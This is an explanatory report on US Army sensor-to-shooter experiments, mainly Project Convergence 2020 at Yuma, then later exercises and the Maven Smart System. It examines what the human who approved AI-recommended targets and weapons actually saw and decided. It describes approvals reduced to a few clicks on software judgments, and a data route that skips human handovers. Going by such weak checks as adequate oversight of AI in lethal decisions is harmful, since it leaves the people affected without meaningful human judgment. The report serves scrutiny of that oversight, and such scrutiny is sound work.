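# Human approval of AI-recommended targets and weapons in US Army sensor-to-shooter experiments

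## What were the Army's sensor-to-shooter experiments, and what did the software do?

Since 2020, the US Army has run sensor-to-shooter experiments, exercises that link the devices that find targets, such as satellites and drones, to the weapons that can hit them. Software picks out possible targets in the sensor data and recommends a weapon for each one. A person, the approver, then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Army says that nothing fires without that person's consent.

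The experiments aimed to shorten sensor-to-shooter time, which C4ISRNET (2020), a defense technology news site, defined as the time between collecting data on a target and ordering a weapon to engage it. Some officers also count the time until the round lands. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, the Army's modernization headquarters, said that a gap of tens of minutes between finding a target and striking it was probably acceptable when the opponent was a country such as Iraq. He did not expect Russia or China to leave that much time. According to Lacdan (2020), in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, Murray told reporters that a future battlefield would be "hyperactive" and so lethal that forces would have to spread out widely to survive.

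### How an artillery strike traditionally runs

Artillery mostly uses indirect fire, which means the gunners cannot see their target. Someone else has to find it, and usually another person decides whether it is worth firing at. That is why a strike involves so many steps and people.

The fullest public account of the steps is the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), a field manual. It replaced a 2015 text in force during the first experiments, but the Army wrote in the new one that the method was "not new or revolutionary". Much of the deciding happens before anyone has seen a target, when the commander approves a list of the targets most worth destroying, standards for how recent and accurate a report must be, and a table of when and how to attack each kind of target. Intelligence officers, artillery officers and a military lawyer help prepare these.

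Once the fighting starts, a forward observer, drone, radar or satellite may detect a vehicle. At headquarters, a staff officer called the collection manager directs the sensors. The next step is identification, which for the U.S. Army means confirming that what was detected is one of the targets on the commander's list. If the first sensor leaves doubt, the collection manager sends another. The report to the artillery staff gives the target's location, the likely error in that location, and how long the target will probably stay there. If the target is moving, someone has to keep tracking it, because an old location is of little use to a gun crew.

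An artillery officer who sits with the intelligence staff checks the report against the commander's list and standards and works out the target's priority. Unplanned targets go through the same process, but the staff also consider whether to shoot now, later or not at all. They weigh each one against the others in the queue, consider the danger it poses to friendly troops, and estimate how soon it will leave.

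The fire support staff, the officers who coordinate artillery with the rest of the force, choose a weapon for each target, a step called target-weapon pairing. They consider which guns are in range and free, what ammunition those guns have, how accurate they are, and how much damage the commander wants. They use software to estimate the effect of a given munition. If none of their own weapons is suitable, they pass the target to the staff of a higher headquarters.

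The staff, advised by the lawyer, also have to clear the strike, which means making sure it is lawful and safe. They estimate the harm to civilians and check for places the military has forbidden its units to hit. They also have to know where friendly troops are, and friendly aircraft too, because long-range shells fly high. In the Army's big training exercises, any fire above a set altitude, typically 20,000 feet, needs clearance through division and corps headquarters, according to an article on DVIDS, the military's media service. The commander has the final say and may delegate it.

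The mission reaches the guns only at this point. A fire direction center, a small team with the firing unit, turns the target's location into settings for the weapon. The U.S. Marine Corps, which works the same way, calls the observer the "eyes" of the system and the fire direction center its "brain". After the rounds land, observers or analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to shoot again.

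In the field, these steps overlap, and a unit that has rehearsed well can clear some targets in advance and let an observer call a particular battery directly. But when a target turned up unexpectedly, most of the time went on handovers. Several people, often in different headquarters, each received a report, passed it on by radio, telephone or another computer system, and waited for an answer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with the soldiers, officials and contractors behind a later targeting system, described the process without such software as manual and inefficient, with room for error from collecting the data to granting permission. C4ISRNET reported that even making sure two units were not about to fire at the same target took a phone call.

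### Project Convergence 2020

In Project Convergence, the Army tried to find out how many of those handovers a network of machines could do instead. Army Futures Command planned it as a yearly series, and the Army called it a "campaign of learning", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2021). It was also the Army's contribution to a larger Defense Department plan to join the sensors and weapons of all the services in a single network.

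The first event took place at Yuma Proving Ground, a desert test range in Arizona, from 11 August to 18 September 2020, and the Army followed it with demonstrations on 21 and 23 September. More than 800 soldiers and civilians took part, according to *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020). The Congressional Research Service gave about 500 participants and an end date of 1 September. The Army's dates are probably right, since they also appear in *U.S. Army Network Cross Functional Team displays full-force network lethality technologies* (Alkana, 2020), written at Yuma that month.

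The scenario was a war in 2035 against an enemy with strong long-range defenses. Satellites found targets that might be part of those defenses, aircraft then targeted the enemy's long-range weapons, and finally ground units used sensor data to fire on what remained. The experiment focused on brigades (formations of a few thousand soldiers) and the units below them.

The equipment tested at Yuma was far from finished. Murray said the technologies were "very immature" in a webcast hosted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and covered by Breaking Defense. He said that almost none of them came from an established procurement program and that people were rewriting code every night to fix problems. The Army built the radio network specially for the event. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, said afterwards that the network would not work at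 a larger scale, and some of the shots missed, as Lacdan reported. The results therefore show what the software could do on a prepared range with its developers standing by.

### What each program did

Three programs handled most of the steps from satellite image to firing order. The first was Prometheus, an artificial intelligence system still in development. Satellites in low Earth orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, where Prometheus combined the data and identified targets, which observers and intelligence analysts would otherwise have done. An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. C4ISRNET did not report an error rate.

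Other targets came from a Gray Eagle, a large Army drone. It carried software called Dead Center that identified threats on board, so nobody had to send the raw video to a command post first. The drone also carried the Maven Smart System, a product of the Defense Department's main effort to analyze drone video with AI, and the Army used the flight to compare the two systems.

The Tactical Assault Kit was a map that showed the battlefield from above, with friendly and enemy forces marked on it. When Prometheus or another system identified a threat, the location appeared on the map automatically. The program made no choices of its own. It matters here because a person would have seen the target on this screen and decided how much of the evidence to look at, by opening images of the target or a live video feed.

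FIRESTORM (Fires Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations) matched targets with weapons. Army engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey developed the program, which ran inside the Tactical Assault Kit. When a new threat appeared on the map, FIRESTORM recommended a weapon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats, among other factors. An operator could accept the recommendation with a few clicks, which sent the order to the soldiers or the weapon concerned. The program also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, without the need for a phone call.

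Coffman called FIRESTORM "a computer brain that recommends the best shooter", but the software seems to have been simpler than that. Ketula Patel, who managed the program, described its logic in AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) as a decision tree, a series of branching tests. The 2020 version had only one "decision node", and Patel expected many more in the 2021 version. Patel thought the main benefit was better choices, because the program looked for the best weapon while a hurried staff might take any that was free. Patel also said that the team had no figures for this yet and would get them from simulations in fiscal year 2022, so officials who praised FIRESTORM in 2020 for finding the best shooter did not have measurements showing that it did.

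Patel told AFCEA that a tank commander who sees a target would still engage it as they think best. FIRESTORM would help when a platoon faced more targets than it could handle, by finding other units to take some of them, or when a threat was beyond the crew's line of sight. According to the U.S. Army's *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, the program is for brigades and smaller units, while the Army's main artillery software does a similar job for the headquarters above them.

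Of the steps in the traditional sequence, the software clearly took over identifying the target, locating it and choosing the weapon, and it also carried the order to the shooter. It is less clear how targets were prioritized. FIRESTORM counted the other threats, but neither C4ISRNET nor the Army's reports from Yuma describe any person or program ranking the targets against a commander's list. The 2020 accounts credit FIRESTORM with only one of the checks that make up clearance, the check against double firing. A year later, Patel still listed help with airspace as a future improvement.

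The Army says it cut the sensor-to-shooter process from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, probably partly through faster computing and partly by asking fewer people. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War* reports that target coordinates at Yuma reached a weapon without first going through the slow procedure of passing data to higher headquarters, although a human still approved the pairing. Skipping that procedure does little harm on a test range, where presumably nobody had to look for civilians or negotiate with another division over airspace. In a war, somebody has to do those things, either at the time or beforehand.

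The XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army's rapid-deployment headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, began a separate exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, in the same year. It started as a table-top exercise in the headquarters basement (St Clair 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*) and grew into live-fire events built around the Maven Smart System.

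### In the loop and on the loop

When a system has a human in the loop, the process stops at an approval point, and no weapon fires until a person approves that particular engagement. In the first engagement demonstrated at Yuma, for example, FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon, operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired.

With a human on the loop, the system may act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects US Navy ships, works this way in its automatic mode. It detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile by itself, but a sailor can order it to hold. If the sailor does nothing, the Phalanx will fire, whereas at Yuma there would have been no shot unless a person acted.

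Requiring a person's approval guards against a machine firing unasked. It does much less to address errors in the machine's recommendations, because the definition requires only a yes and does not specify what the person must know before approving, how long they should have to decide, or whether they are expected to refuse sometimes.

When reporters at Yuma asked how the Army was applying the Defense Department's new principles for the ethical use of AI, Coffman pointed to the human in the loop. The software had found and located the targets, he told C4ISRNET, and "a human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." In a traditional strike, that approval came after an observer had seen the target, analysts had confirmed it and staff had picked the gun. At Yuma, software had done most of that work before anyone was asked to approve the shot. The Army says that a person always decided,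 which raises the question of what deciding involved.

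## What did a person approve at Yuma in 2020, and who was that person?

The reporters whom the Army invited to Yuma agree that a person approved something before the cannon fired, but they differ on what it was. None of them gave the person's name, rank or unit. Most of their reporting covers the Army's demonstrations for visitors on 21 and 23 September 2020. Over the full six weeks, the Army used satellite data more than 350 times, according to AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*, so the reporters saw only a small part of the experiment.

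### The shot at 40 kilometers

The best-documented engagement opened the demonstration on 23 September. C4ISRNET described it from the satellite to the gun, and other reporters described some of the steps in between.

The process began with people telling military and intelligence satellites where to look. In Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data ‘From Space To Mud’*, Willie Nelson, who led Army Futures Command's work on space, explained that the Army did not operate these satellites but requested information about a specific area and got it back quickly.

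The images went to the ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, 1,300 miles north of the range. In the exercise, the base stood in for a theater headquarters, the command that runs a whole war zone, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Improvised Mode’* (2020). Prometheus searched the images there and picked out a target. Nelson said analysts would have needed hours for the same search. The targets in this phase were anti-aircraft missile launchers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*. None of the reporters mentioned an analyst checking the image before the target went forward.

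An operator at the ground station then sent a message with the target's data to Yuma, Aviation Week reported. During the exercise, this handover took some manual work because the ground station gave a target's position as an eight-digit grid reference, while the artillery's fire-control software required ten digits. Until programmers fixed the mismatch, a soldier told Breaking Defense, "the operator has to go in there and add a zero." This did not make the position more precise.

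At Yuma, the target appeared on the shared map, the Tactical Assault Kit, and FIRESTORM recommended the Extended-Range Cannon, a prototype self-propelled howitzer. The operators approved the recommendation with a few clicks, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away. On large screens, visitors could watch recommendations appear, often "in the blink of an eye", and operators rapidly approve them, according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020).

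By then, the recommendation contained several judgments that different people would have made in a traditional strike. Prometheus had identified the object as an enemy launcher and located it. FIRESTORM had picked the gun and checked that no other weapon was firing at the same target. It may also have given this target priority over others. C4ISRNET doesn't mention that step, but Coffman, who directed the exercise, said in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* that FIRESTORM could rank potential targets. AFCEA reported that, according to officials at Yuma, the program also chose weapons that would not interfere with aircraft. That check was probably basic, since Patel still wanted to improve it a year later.

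The operators accepted all of this together. No reporter described a way for an operator to question the identification while accepting the choice of gun.

The choice was also easy. Murray said the experiment linked "less than a handful" of sensors and shooters, according to Army Times' *Inside Project Convergence*, and Lacdan described a plan for the demonstration days with two sensors, two shooters and two targets. The targets were mockups of enemy vehicles spread across the range, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper covering the US forces. Presumably everyone in the room knew that any enemy shown on the map was a target the Army had placed there.

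### One approval or two?

C4ISRNET reported a single approval in this engagement, when the operators accepted the cannon. AFCEA reported two. In its version, a person had to approve the target that the software had found, the software then picked a weapon, and a person confirmed that weapon's release.

Stars and Stripes covered the demonstration on 21 September, which seems to have included the same scenario. A satellite spotted an object, and FIRESTORM determined that it was an enemy air defense weapon, prioritized it as a target and recommended a howitzer. "At that point a human finally became involved in the process," the newspaper reported. A commander decided to strike, and the soldiers at the gun fired.

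In AFCEA's account, someone judged the target before the software proposed a weapon, whereas in Stars and Stripes' account the commander received a finished proposal and only had to decide whether to carry it out.

Neither report settles the matter. Stars and Stripes credited FIRESTORM with recognizing the launcher, but C4ISRNET and Nelson said that was Prometheus's job. A reporter who treated the two programs as one could easily have missed a human step between them. AFCEA's version comes from what officials said at a media roundtable on 23 September. It closely resembles Coffman's answer to reporters at Yuma about ethics, in which software found and located the targets and a person agreed to shoot. So AFCEA probably recorded officials' description of the procedure rather than an eyewitness account of two approvals.

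The accounts may differ because there were two approvals. The operator at Lewis-McChord may have approved the target by sending its data to Yuma, while the operators in Arizona approved the gun. Visitors in Arizona would have seen only the later step. This is a guess, since Aviation Week reported only that the operator sent a message, and a person can forward a message, or add a zero to it, without judging whether the target is real.

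Some of the people who approved weapons may have been outside Arizona. Breaking Defense reported that, before the demonstrations, Murray described a plan in which the headquarters in Washington State would itself calculate the best weapon. Coffman later told the same outlet that FIRESTORM, at Yuma, linked sensors and weapons for divisions and smaller formations, while a separate hub at Lewis-McChord tested long-range fire support for the whole theater. C4ISRNET and Stars and Stripes credited FIRESTORM with choosing the howitzer, so that weapon was probably approved at Yuma.

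AFCEA did not report whether the same person gave both approvals. If one analyst looks at the satellite image and someone elsewhere checks the map for friendly troops, each may catch an error that the other can't see. A second click by the same operator on the same screen adds very little protection.

The accounts also don't describe any operator rejecting a recommendation. C4ISRNET wrote that operators could "assess" a recommendation before following it, but no reporter explained what happened if they rejected one. The program might have offered another gun, or the operators might have had to choose one themselves.

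### Confirming that the target was an enemy

Coffman told Breaking Defense in September that before either a direct or an indirect shot, "a human must confirm that those are enemy or a threat." This is stricter than requiring a person to agree to fire, because confirming a claim takes evidence beyond the claim itself. At Yuma, that evidence could have come from the drones that operators sent to check some of Prometheus's finds.

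The clearest example is a shot from later in the demonstrations. According to Fox News, operators at Lewis-McChord found a BM-30, a truck that launches large rockets, and sent its details to a helicopter at Yuma. The helicopter sent ahead a small drone that found the launcher, and the cannon then hit the launcher from 56 kilometers away. Aviation Week reported that data from the helicopter and its drones fed FIRESTORM, which recommended the weapon.

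A satellite and a drone had both located this target before the gun fired, which is better evidence than a satellite image alone. Neither report makes clear whether a person watched the drone's video or the drone only sent another set of coordinates. If it sent only coordinates, an operator would know that they matched the satellite's but would not have seen the target.

No reporter mentioned a drone in the 40-kilometer engagement. The software let the operators open the satellite image on the map, and they may have done so. If they didn't, they approved Prometheus's identification on trust.

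Some shots from the air are even harder to reconstruct. In one, a Gray Eagle identified a target and directed a second drone to drop a glide bomb on it, according to C4ISRNET. In another, Aviation Week reported, an object-recognition program found an armored vehicle serving as a command post, and a Gray Eagle that was flying itself destroyed it with a Hellfire missile. Neither account mentions a person acting between the identification and the shot. Someone probably did, since C4ISRNET also reported that the Army kept a human in the loop in every engagement that used AI. But nobody described who released the bomb or the missile, or what that person saw beforehand.

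The approver might even have been a soldier on the ground. In Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* (2020), Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who ran the Army's aviation modernization, said troops with the map on a smartphone could take some control of a passing drone to point its sensors, change its course or have it strike a target. A soldier who ordered a strike this way would choose the target as well as approve the shot. But Rugen was explaining what the equipment allowed, and the reporters who attended the demonstrations did not describe a soldier doing this.

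### Direct fire and "slew to cue"

A direct-fire gunner can approve a target in a way that a howitzer crew cannot, because the gunner sees the target and the crew never sees one 40 kilometers away.

The direct-fire shots came in the last phase, when ground vehicles attacked what remained of the enemy force. The Army was still developing the vehicles it wanted for this, so it used Humvees and other armored trucks. Many of these trucks have a remote weapon station, a roof-mounted gun that a gunner operates from inside, using a joystick and screens that show the view from the weapon's sensors.

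A computer can aim such a gun because its controls are electric. FIRESTORM sent a target's position to the weapon station and the gun turned to face it, a capability called "slew to cue". The automation stopped once the gun had turned. "The human has to pull the trigger," Coffman told Breaking Defense, adding that the gunner decides whether to fire based on what is in the sights.

This gave the gunner a view of the target itself, which a person at a map might lack. If the software sent the position of a friendly truck, the gunner had a chance to recognize it. But the gunner was looking at a vehicle that a machine had already labeled an enemy, through a gun already pointing at it. Coffman did not say whether the gunner could find out why the software had chosen that vehicle.

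The reports are less clear about what happened before the gun turned. Aviation Week reported that recognition software on the vehicles located armored transports, and FIRESTORM "sent" the trucks to hit them. A small drone then found infantry fighting vehicles, and FIRESTORM "directed" soldiers to fire mortars at them until the trucks could hit them directly. Fox News likewise reported that the trucks "were directed to engage" based on FIRESTORM's assessments. An Army writer, Lacdan, listed "tasks the shooters" among the program's functions.

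These verbs suggest orders, whereas C4ISRNET wrote of recommendations that an operator had to accept. Most likely, an operator accepted the recommendation and the software then passed the order on, so the crew saw it as coming from FIRESTORM. If the message instead went straight to the crews, the gunner was the only approver in direct fire. That would be more serious for the mortars, because their crews do not see what they are shooting at and nobody would have checked the target. Coffman said that a person must confirm targets for indirect fire, which rules out unchecked mortar targets if the teams at Yuma followed that rule every time.

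Patel said the following year that FIRESTORM would stay out of direct fire. That remark concerned tank commanders who had already seen their target, so it need not contradict the use of slew to cue at Yuma, where the software pointed gunners toward targets they might not yet have found. In both cases, the crew decided whether to shoot.

### What each person could see

The people who might count as approvers at Yuma had quite different information in front of them.

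| Person | What they had | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator at the Lewis-McChord ground station | Presumably the satellite images and the targets that Prometheus found in them | Send a target's details to Yuma |
| Operator using FIRESTORM | The map of friendly and enemy forces and the recommended weapon; images or live video on request | Accept the recommendation, or presumably decline it |
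| Gunner at a remote weapon station | The view through the weapon's sights, with the gun already facing the target | Fire or hold fire |
| Soldier with the map on a phone | The map, and the view from a passing drone | Redirect the drone or have it strike |
| Howitzer or mortar crew | Firing instructions, without a view of the target | Carry out the order |

The operator using FIRESTORM had the broadest view and could also have had a detailed one by opening the images or video, but no reporter recorded whether anyone did. The map alone would show that the software had classified something at a certain point as an enemy launcher. It would also show nearby friendly units that were reporting their positions. A gunner looking through a sight could easily miss those units.

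On 23 September, the operators may have had information that a headquarters would lack in a war, because cameras were already trained on the targets. C4ISRNET described eight large screens at the front of the room, with the operators seated below them. The upper four showed live video of the range, including the targets, so anyone who looked up could see that the targets were where the map placed them.

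The Army had not decided how much an approver ought to see. Breaking Defense listed as open questions how much data a commander really needs "to make the right call in combat" and which data only clutters the network. These questions had practical importance because the Army had designed the radio network's equipment for one brigade, and the exercise was already pushing it beyond that. Live video takes up far more of a network than a set of coordinates does, so if the network is overloaded, the evidence that would let a person check a target may well be lost before the recommendation to shoot it is.

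### Who gave the approval?

C4ISRNET reported that "operators" approved the shot, while Stars and Stripes reported that "a commander" did. Major General John George, who commanded the Army's research laboratories and engineering centers, referred to a "human operator" in a Fox News interview at Yuma. All three may describe the same event, in which a commander said yes and an operator clicked. In a traditional strike, too, the commander decides and the staff send the order.

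Visitors saw ten operators at monitors in a small warehouse. C4ISRNET called them "Army operators", which could mean soldiers or the Army's civilian employees. Ryan McCarthy, then Secretary of the Army, said he had watched them closely and that they were "simulating a tactical operation". So they were acting out the work of a headquarters, and the commander was probably playing a part as well.

Accounts of Yuma also used "operator" for people doing different jobs. Alkana's report included a photograph of "operators" who were managing the radio network and fixing faults in it. The operator in Aviation Week's account ran a satellite ground station in another state. Some of the ten people in the warehouse may therefore have had no part in approving targets.

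The strongest evidence that ordinary troops did not use FIRESTORM in 2020 comes from the next year. AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021), which drew on an interview with Patel, reported that soldiers would use the system and give feedback "for the first time" at the 2021 exercise. Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, drew a similar contrast at an event published as *Project Convergence* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said the 2020 exercise was "very small", with about 30 technologies and one main task, shortening the time from sensor to shooter. The 2021 exercise included parts of the 82nd Airborne Division, with the division's commander and staff in the field.

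Soldiers crewed the howitzer and worked in the vehicles at Yuma in 2020. *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (Koester, 2020) quotes Coffman on "scientists, engineers and Soldiers putting their hands on equipment". This doesn't necessarily conflict with AFCEA's report. The soldiers may have handled the other equipment while people from the development teams ran FIRESTORM. A few soldiers may instead have used FIRESTORM, and 2021 may only have been the first time the developers collected feedback from a regular unit.

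*The most important thing the Army is doing* (Schauer, 2020) quotes Coffman describing skilled young programmers "sitting next to an operator" and revising the software until it did what the team wanted. Staff from Carnegie Mellon University, which had an Army research contract, also sat beside Army personnel. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the programmers could change FIRESTORM on the spot because the government had developed it and they didn't need a company's permission.

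The people who approved FIRESTORM's recommendations in 2020 were probably a team that the Army had assembled for the experiment, not the fire support staff of a working brigade. The team probably included some of the program's developers. The evidence for this is indirect, and a list of the ten operators could prove it wrong.

If it is right, the approvers differed from wartime approvers in ways that could have made them better or worse at catching mistakes. Someone who helped write the program, or sat next to a person who did, would know its weak points and could ask why it had made a strange choice. A fire support officer in a brigade wouldn't have that help, but would be used to asking whether a target was worth a shell and who else might be near it.

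The approvers were also working in front of their superiors. Koester reported that more than 100 senior Army leaders, including generals of the highest rank, came to see the demonstrations. A refusal would have interrupted a demonstration. The targets were mockups, so a mistaken approval would not have killed anyone.

### The Army's assurances

Army officials made several promises about human control that September, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

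Murray made the broadest claim on 23 September, after the second demonstration, when he said, according to Stars and Stripes, "There will always be, when you have a lethal decision, a human involved." This was true of the engagements that reporters described in detail, since somebody agreed before the howitzer fired and the gunners pulled their own triggers. For the drone strikes, the evidence is C4ISRNET's general statement that a human was in the loop each time. The word "always" makes the claim a promise about future wars, which an experiment in 2020 could not confirm. "Involved" is also a weak term, because it would cover a person who only clicked.

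Coffman made the promise more specific on the same day. He told reporters that the technology to take the human out already existed, but that the Army was "not going to remove a human from the loop" for "decisions of life or death", C4ISRNET reported. When Breaking Defense suggested to him earlier that month that the AI might one day fire the weapons itself, he replied, "That is nowhere on the scope." The reports from Yuma are consistent with humans firing the weapons. It is harder to tell who made the life-or-death decision, because in the 40-kilometer engagement software had classified the object, and perhaps chosen it as the next target, before the operators agreed to anything.

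George claimed less in his Fox News interview, and his account fits the evidence better. He said that FIRESTORM paired a weapon with a target, and that it was then up to the operator to say "you fire that one and you fire that one." This matches what C4ISRNET saw. George did not suggest that the operator had examined the target.

Schauer, writing for the Army on 28 September, reported officials as saying that people would remain the "ultimate decision makers" on the battlefield. The evidence from Yuma supports this if "ultimate" means last, but is weaker if it means that people made the important decisions. Not everyone in the project described the decision makers as only human. Alkana quoted Major Steve Kirchhoff, who led the network team's part in the exercise, describing the network as carrying sensor data to "decision makers, both human and AI".

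Coffman's statement that a person must confirm that a target is an enemy is the most important assurance for catching errors, but it has the least support. It fits direct fire, where the gunner looked at the target, and it may fit the 56-kilometer shot, where a drone went to find the launcher first. AFCEA's report of a separate approval for targets also supports it, but seems to rest on officials' own accounts. Nobody reported that a person looked at a picture of the launcher before the cannon fired the 40-kilometer shot.

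## How did the soldier's part change in later experiments and in war?

After Yuma, targeting software moved from a warehouse full of developers into ordinary units, and by 2026 US forces were using it in a war against Iran. Officials continued to promise that a person would approve each strike. That person's role varied considerably between settings, and public accounts are less detailed the closer they get to combat.

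### FIRESTORM in 2021

Project Convergence 2021 ran from 12 October to 9 November at Yuma and at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Beforehand, Patel, the FIRESTORM program manager, told AFCEA what her team planned to change.

The program would weigh many more factors. In 2020 it had a single decision node, and an operator who could see on the map which guns were in range could probably have guessed its recommendation. The new version would also exchange data with about 20 other systems, including the Air Force's battle management network and a workstation that shows Army staff the air defense picture. Patel said of engineers validating the program that, to judge whether a recommendation was right, "you need to look at all of those factors". An operator has the same problem, with less time and probably no view of the decision tree, so a better recommendation was likely to be harder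 to check.

Patel also wanted FIRESTORM to serve a much wider range of users, from a joint task force commander to the crew of a single tank. The crew would keep control of its own direct fire, for self-defense and to avoid hitting friendly troops. When an intelligence system or a higher headquarters found a target the crew couldn't see, the program would warn the crew and look for another unit to fire.

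The tank commander may know the ground better than anyone but would presumably not approve the shot at the distant target, because the weapon belongs to another unit. Patel did not explain who would approve it, though that person probably sat at a laptop. FIRESTORM had been partly integrated with the soldiers' phone software, but Patel said the phone version's decision aids and algorithms were less mature.

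Patel said the team was also "still figuring out" what a commander would want to see on the screen from the different branches of the staff. Breaking Defense had listed much the same question as open at Yuma a year earlier.

### The British "decider" in 2022

In October and November 2022, 450 British soldiers joined American and Australian forces in California for that year's Project Convergence. *Project Convergence 22*, a British Army public guide to the exercise, calls the person between the sensor and the weapon the "Decider" and describes the job more fully than any of the American accounts from Yuma do.

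The guide gives an invented example in which a Watchkeeper drone, or soldiers hiding on the ground, spot what they take to be an isolated enemy tank. If the tank is firing on friendly troops, soldiers may destroy it with a Javelin anti-tank missile under authority their commanders have delegated, as long as this does not expose them to more danger. If there is more time, they report the tank to headquarters, where staff combine the sighting with other reports, increasingly with the help of AI.

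The decider then judges what to do about the tank. Four other targets a kilometer away may pose a more urgent threat. The decider may also leave the tank alone and watch where it goes, because it could lead to more enemy positions. If the decider chooses to attack, headquarters sends the order to a suitable weapon, which in this exercise might be an M270 rocket launcher. The soldiers who found the tank can then check the damage.

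This is a bigger job than the operators at Yuma seem to have had. The British decider first asks whether to hit the target at all, and may have good reason to refuse even when the identification is perfect. That probably also helps catch errors, since people who often refuse for tactical reasons are used to thinking about a target before they approve it. But the guide describes how the process should work, and is not evidence that any officer in California refused a target.

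By contrast, in one experiment in the same exercise, automation and sensors on an F-35 fighter jet would communicate with the rocket launcher so that it could strike "without the need for HQ". The decider in the British scheme is at headquarters, so somebody else would have to decide. The jet's pilot could do it. The launcher's crew could too, but they would be firing at something they could not see. Commanders might also approve a whole class of targets beforehand, somewhat as they do for the Javelin, but then a human would have approved the strike without considering that particular target.

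The British Army did not explain which arrangement it meant. Removing a headquarters is very different from removing every human, and the guide does not claim that every human was removed.

### Passing data without a person in 2024

In March 2024, officials at Camp Pendleton in California told reporters about that year's event. They said soldiers could now send information to foreign partners and other services "without routing data through a human", according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment*. The quoted phrase, which is easy to misread, refers to sending information.

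Alex Miller, a science adviser to the Army's chief of staff, was talking about the movement of data when he made the remark. He explained that the Army had taken care not to classify information more highly than necessary. Presumably somebody had previously checked what could pass between networks. Miller did not say that anyone had stopped approving strikes, which is a separate task from clearing a file for release to an ally.

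The operator at Yuma who added a zero to each grid reference was doing similar work. Software that takes over such a step removes little human judgment if the person was only transferring numbers, but more if the person also noticed when a report looked odd. Defense One did not describe what the people on these routes had been doing, so it is hard to say which applies.

The Army also tried a shared board modeled on kanban, a method software developers use to show everyone the state of each task. Staff had previously shared targeting data through PowerPoint slides and dashboards. The board could well help an approver, who would see the same information as everyone else, including what work remained on a target.

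Coffman, by then a lieutenant general and the deputy commander of Army Futures Command, said that with a common picture of the battlefield "we've identified the one shooter so we don't waste missiles needlessly." He did not say whether an officer or a program identified the shooter.

### How a strike gets approved in Maven

While the Army tested new equipment in Project Convergence, the XVIII Airborne Corps used its Scarlet Dragon exercises to work out how a functioning headquarters could approve strikes on a screen. Probasco and her research team watched one of the exercises in June 2023 and also conducted interviews. They classify the Maven Smart System as a decision-support system, meaning software whose recommendations a person may accept or reject.

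Maven first combines images and other readings from many sensors, including commercial and military satellites that the Army's fire support staff could not otherwise use easily. Algorithms search the images and highlight some, which an intelligence analyst then reviews. The software sends the request to the people who choose targets and through the chain of command for permission to strike. The mission then goes to a firing unit and finally back to analysts, who examine the damage and can store their assessment in the system.

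In the exercises, units also practice narrowing the possible targets to the lawful ones, a step missing from the accounts of Yuma. The exercises begin as simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

On paper, at least two people review a target in Maven before anyone fires. An analyst judges whether the picture shows a target, and a decision-maker judges whether to attack it. This resembles the separate approvals that officials described to AFCEA in 2020, but Probasco had watched soldiers using the system. Probasco's study gives the clearest public description of how approval works in any of the Army's exercises, although it was about how the corps built the software and deliberately left out operational details.

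An analyst who reviews highlighted images can reject a false alarm, but will not find a launcher the algorithm overlooked unless they also check the other images. Maven can restrict data and change its interface according to a user's role or security clearance. This lets allies share the system, but the officer who approves a strike may see a different screen from the analyst who checked the image. The officer then relies on the analyst as well as the software, much as a commander relies on staff in a traditional strike.

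Soldiers did catch at least one fault. They told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, although it still worked. They went to the developers, who improved it for a range of conditions. The corps and its contractors ran development in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, which gave soldiers a regular way to report such problems.

This is encouraging because it shows that users were paying attention to the quality of the software's output. But spotting the one wrong target in a queue of good ones is a different skill. A drop in performance shows up over many images, and users don't have to notice it before a particular shell lands.

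### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Scarlet Dragon became famous for how few staff it needed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military's cell for time-critical targets, those it had to hit quickly or lose, drew on more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard it as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. According to Probasco, the XVIII Airborne Corps matched its performance with about 20 people.

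The cell in 2003 was dealing with a real enemy and real civilians in a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets in an exercise. The figure is still striking and is probably good evidence that the software removed a lot of clerical work.

The comparison between 2,000 people and 20 is weaker evidence about human judgment. Some of the 2,000 must have been copying coordinates from one system to another, and that work is no loss. Others would have been studying photographs or asking difficult questions. When 20 people do the work, each has to approve or check a much larger share of the targets. Army leaders wanted to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen.

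General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, the corps's commander, judged the team by how efficiently it could target rather than by a schedule of software milestones. That left the developers free to change course, which Probasco considers a reason for their success. A team judged on efficiency has less reason to find out how often an approver stops a bad strike. Kurilla later led US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, and promoted the same approach there.

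### Newer exercises and tools

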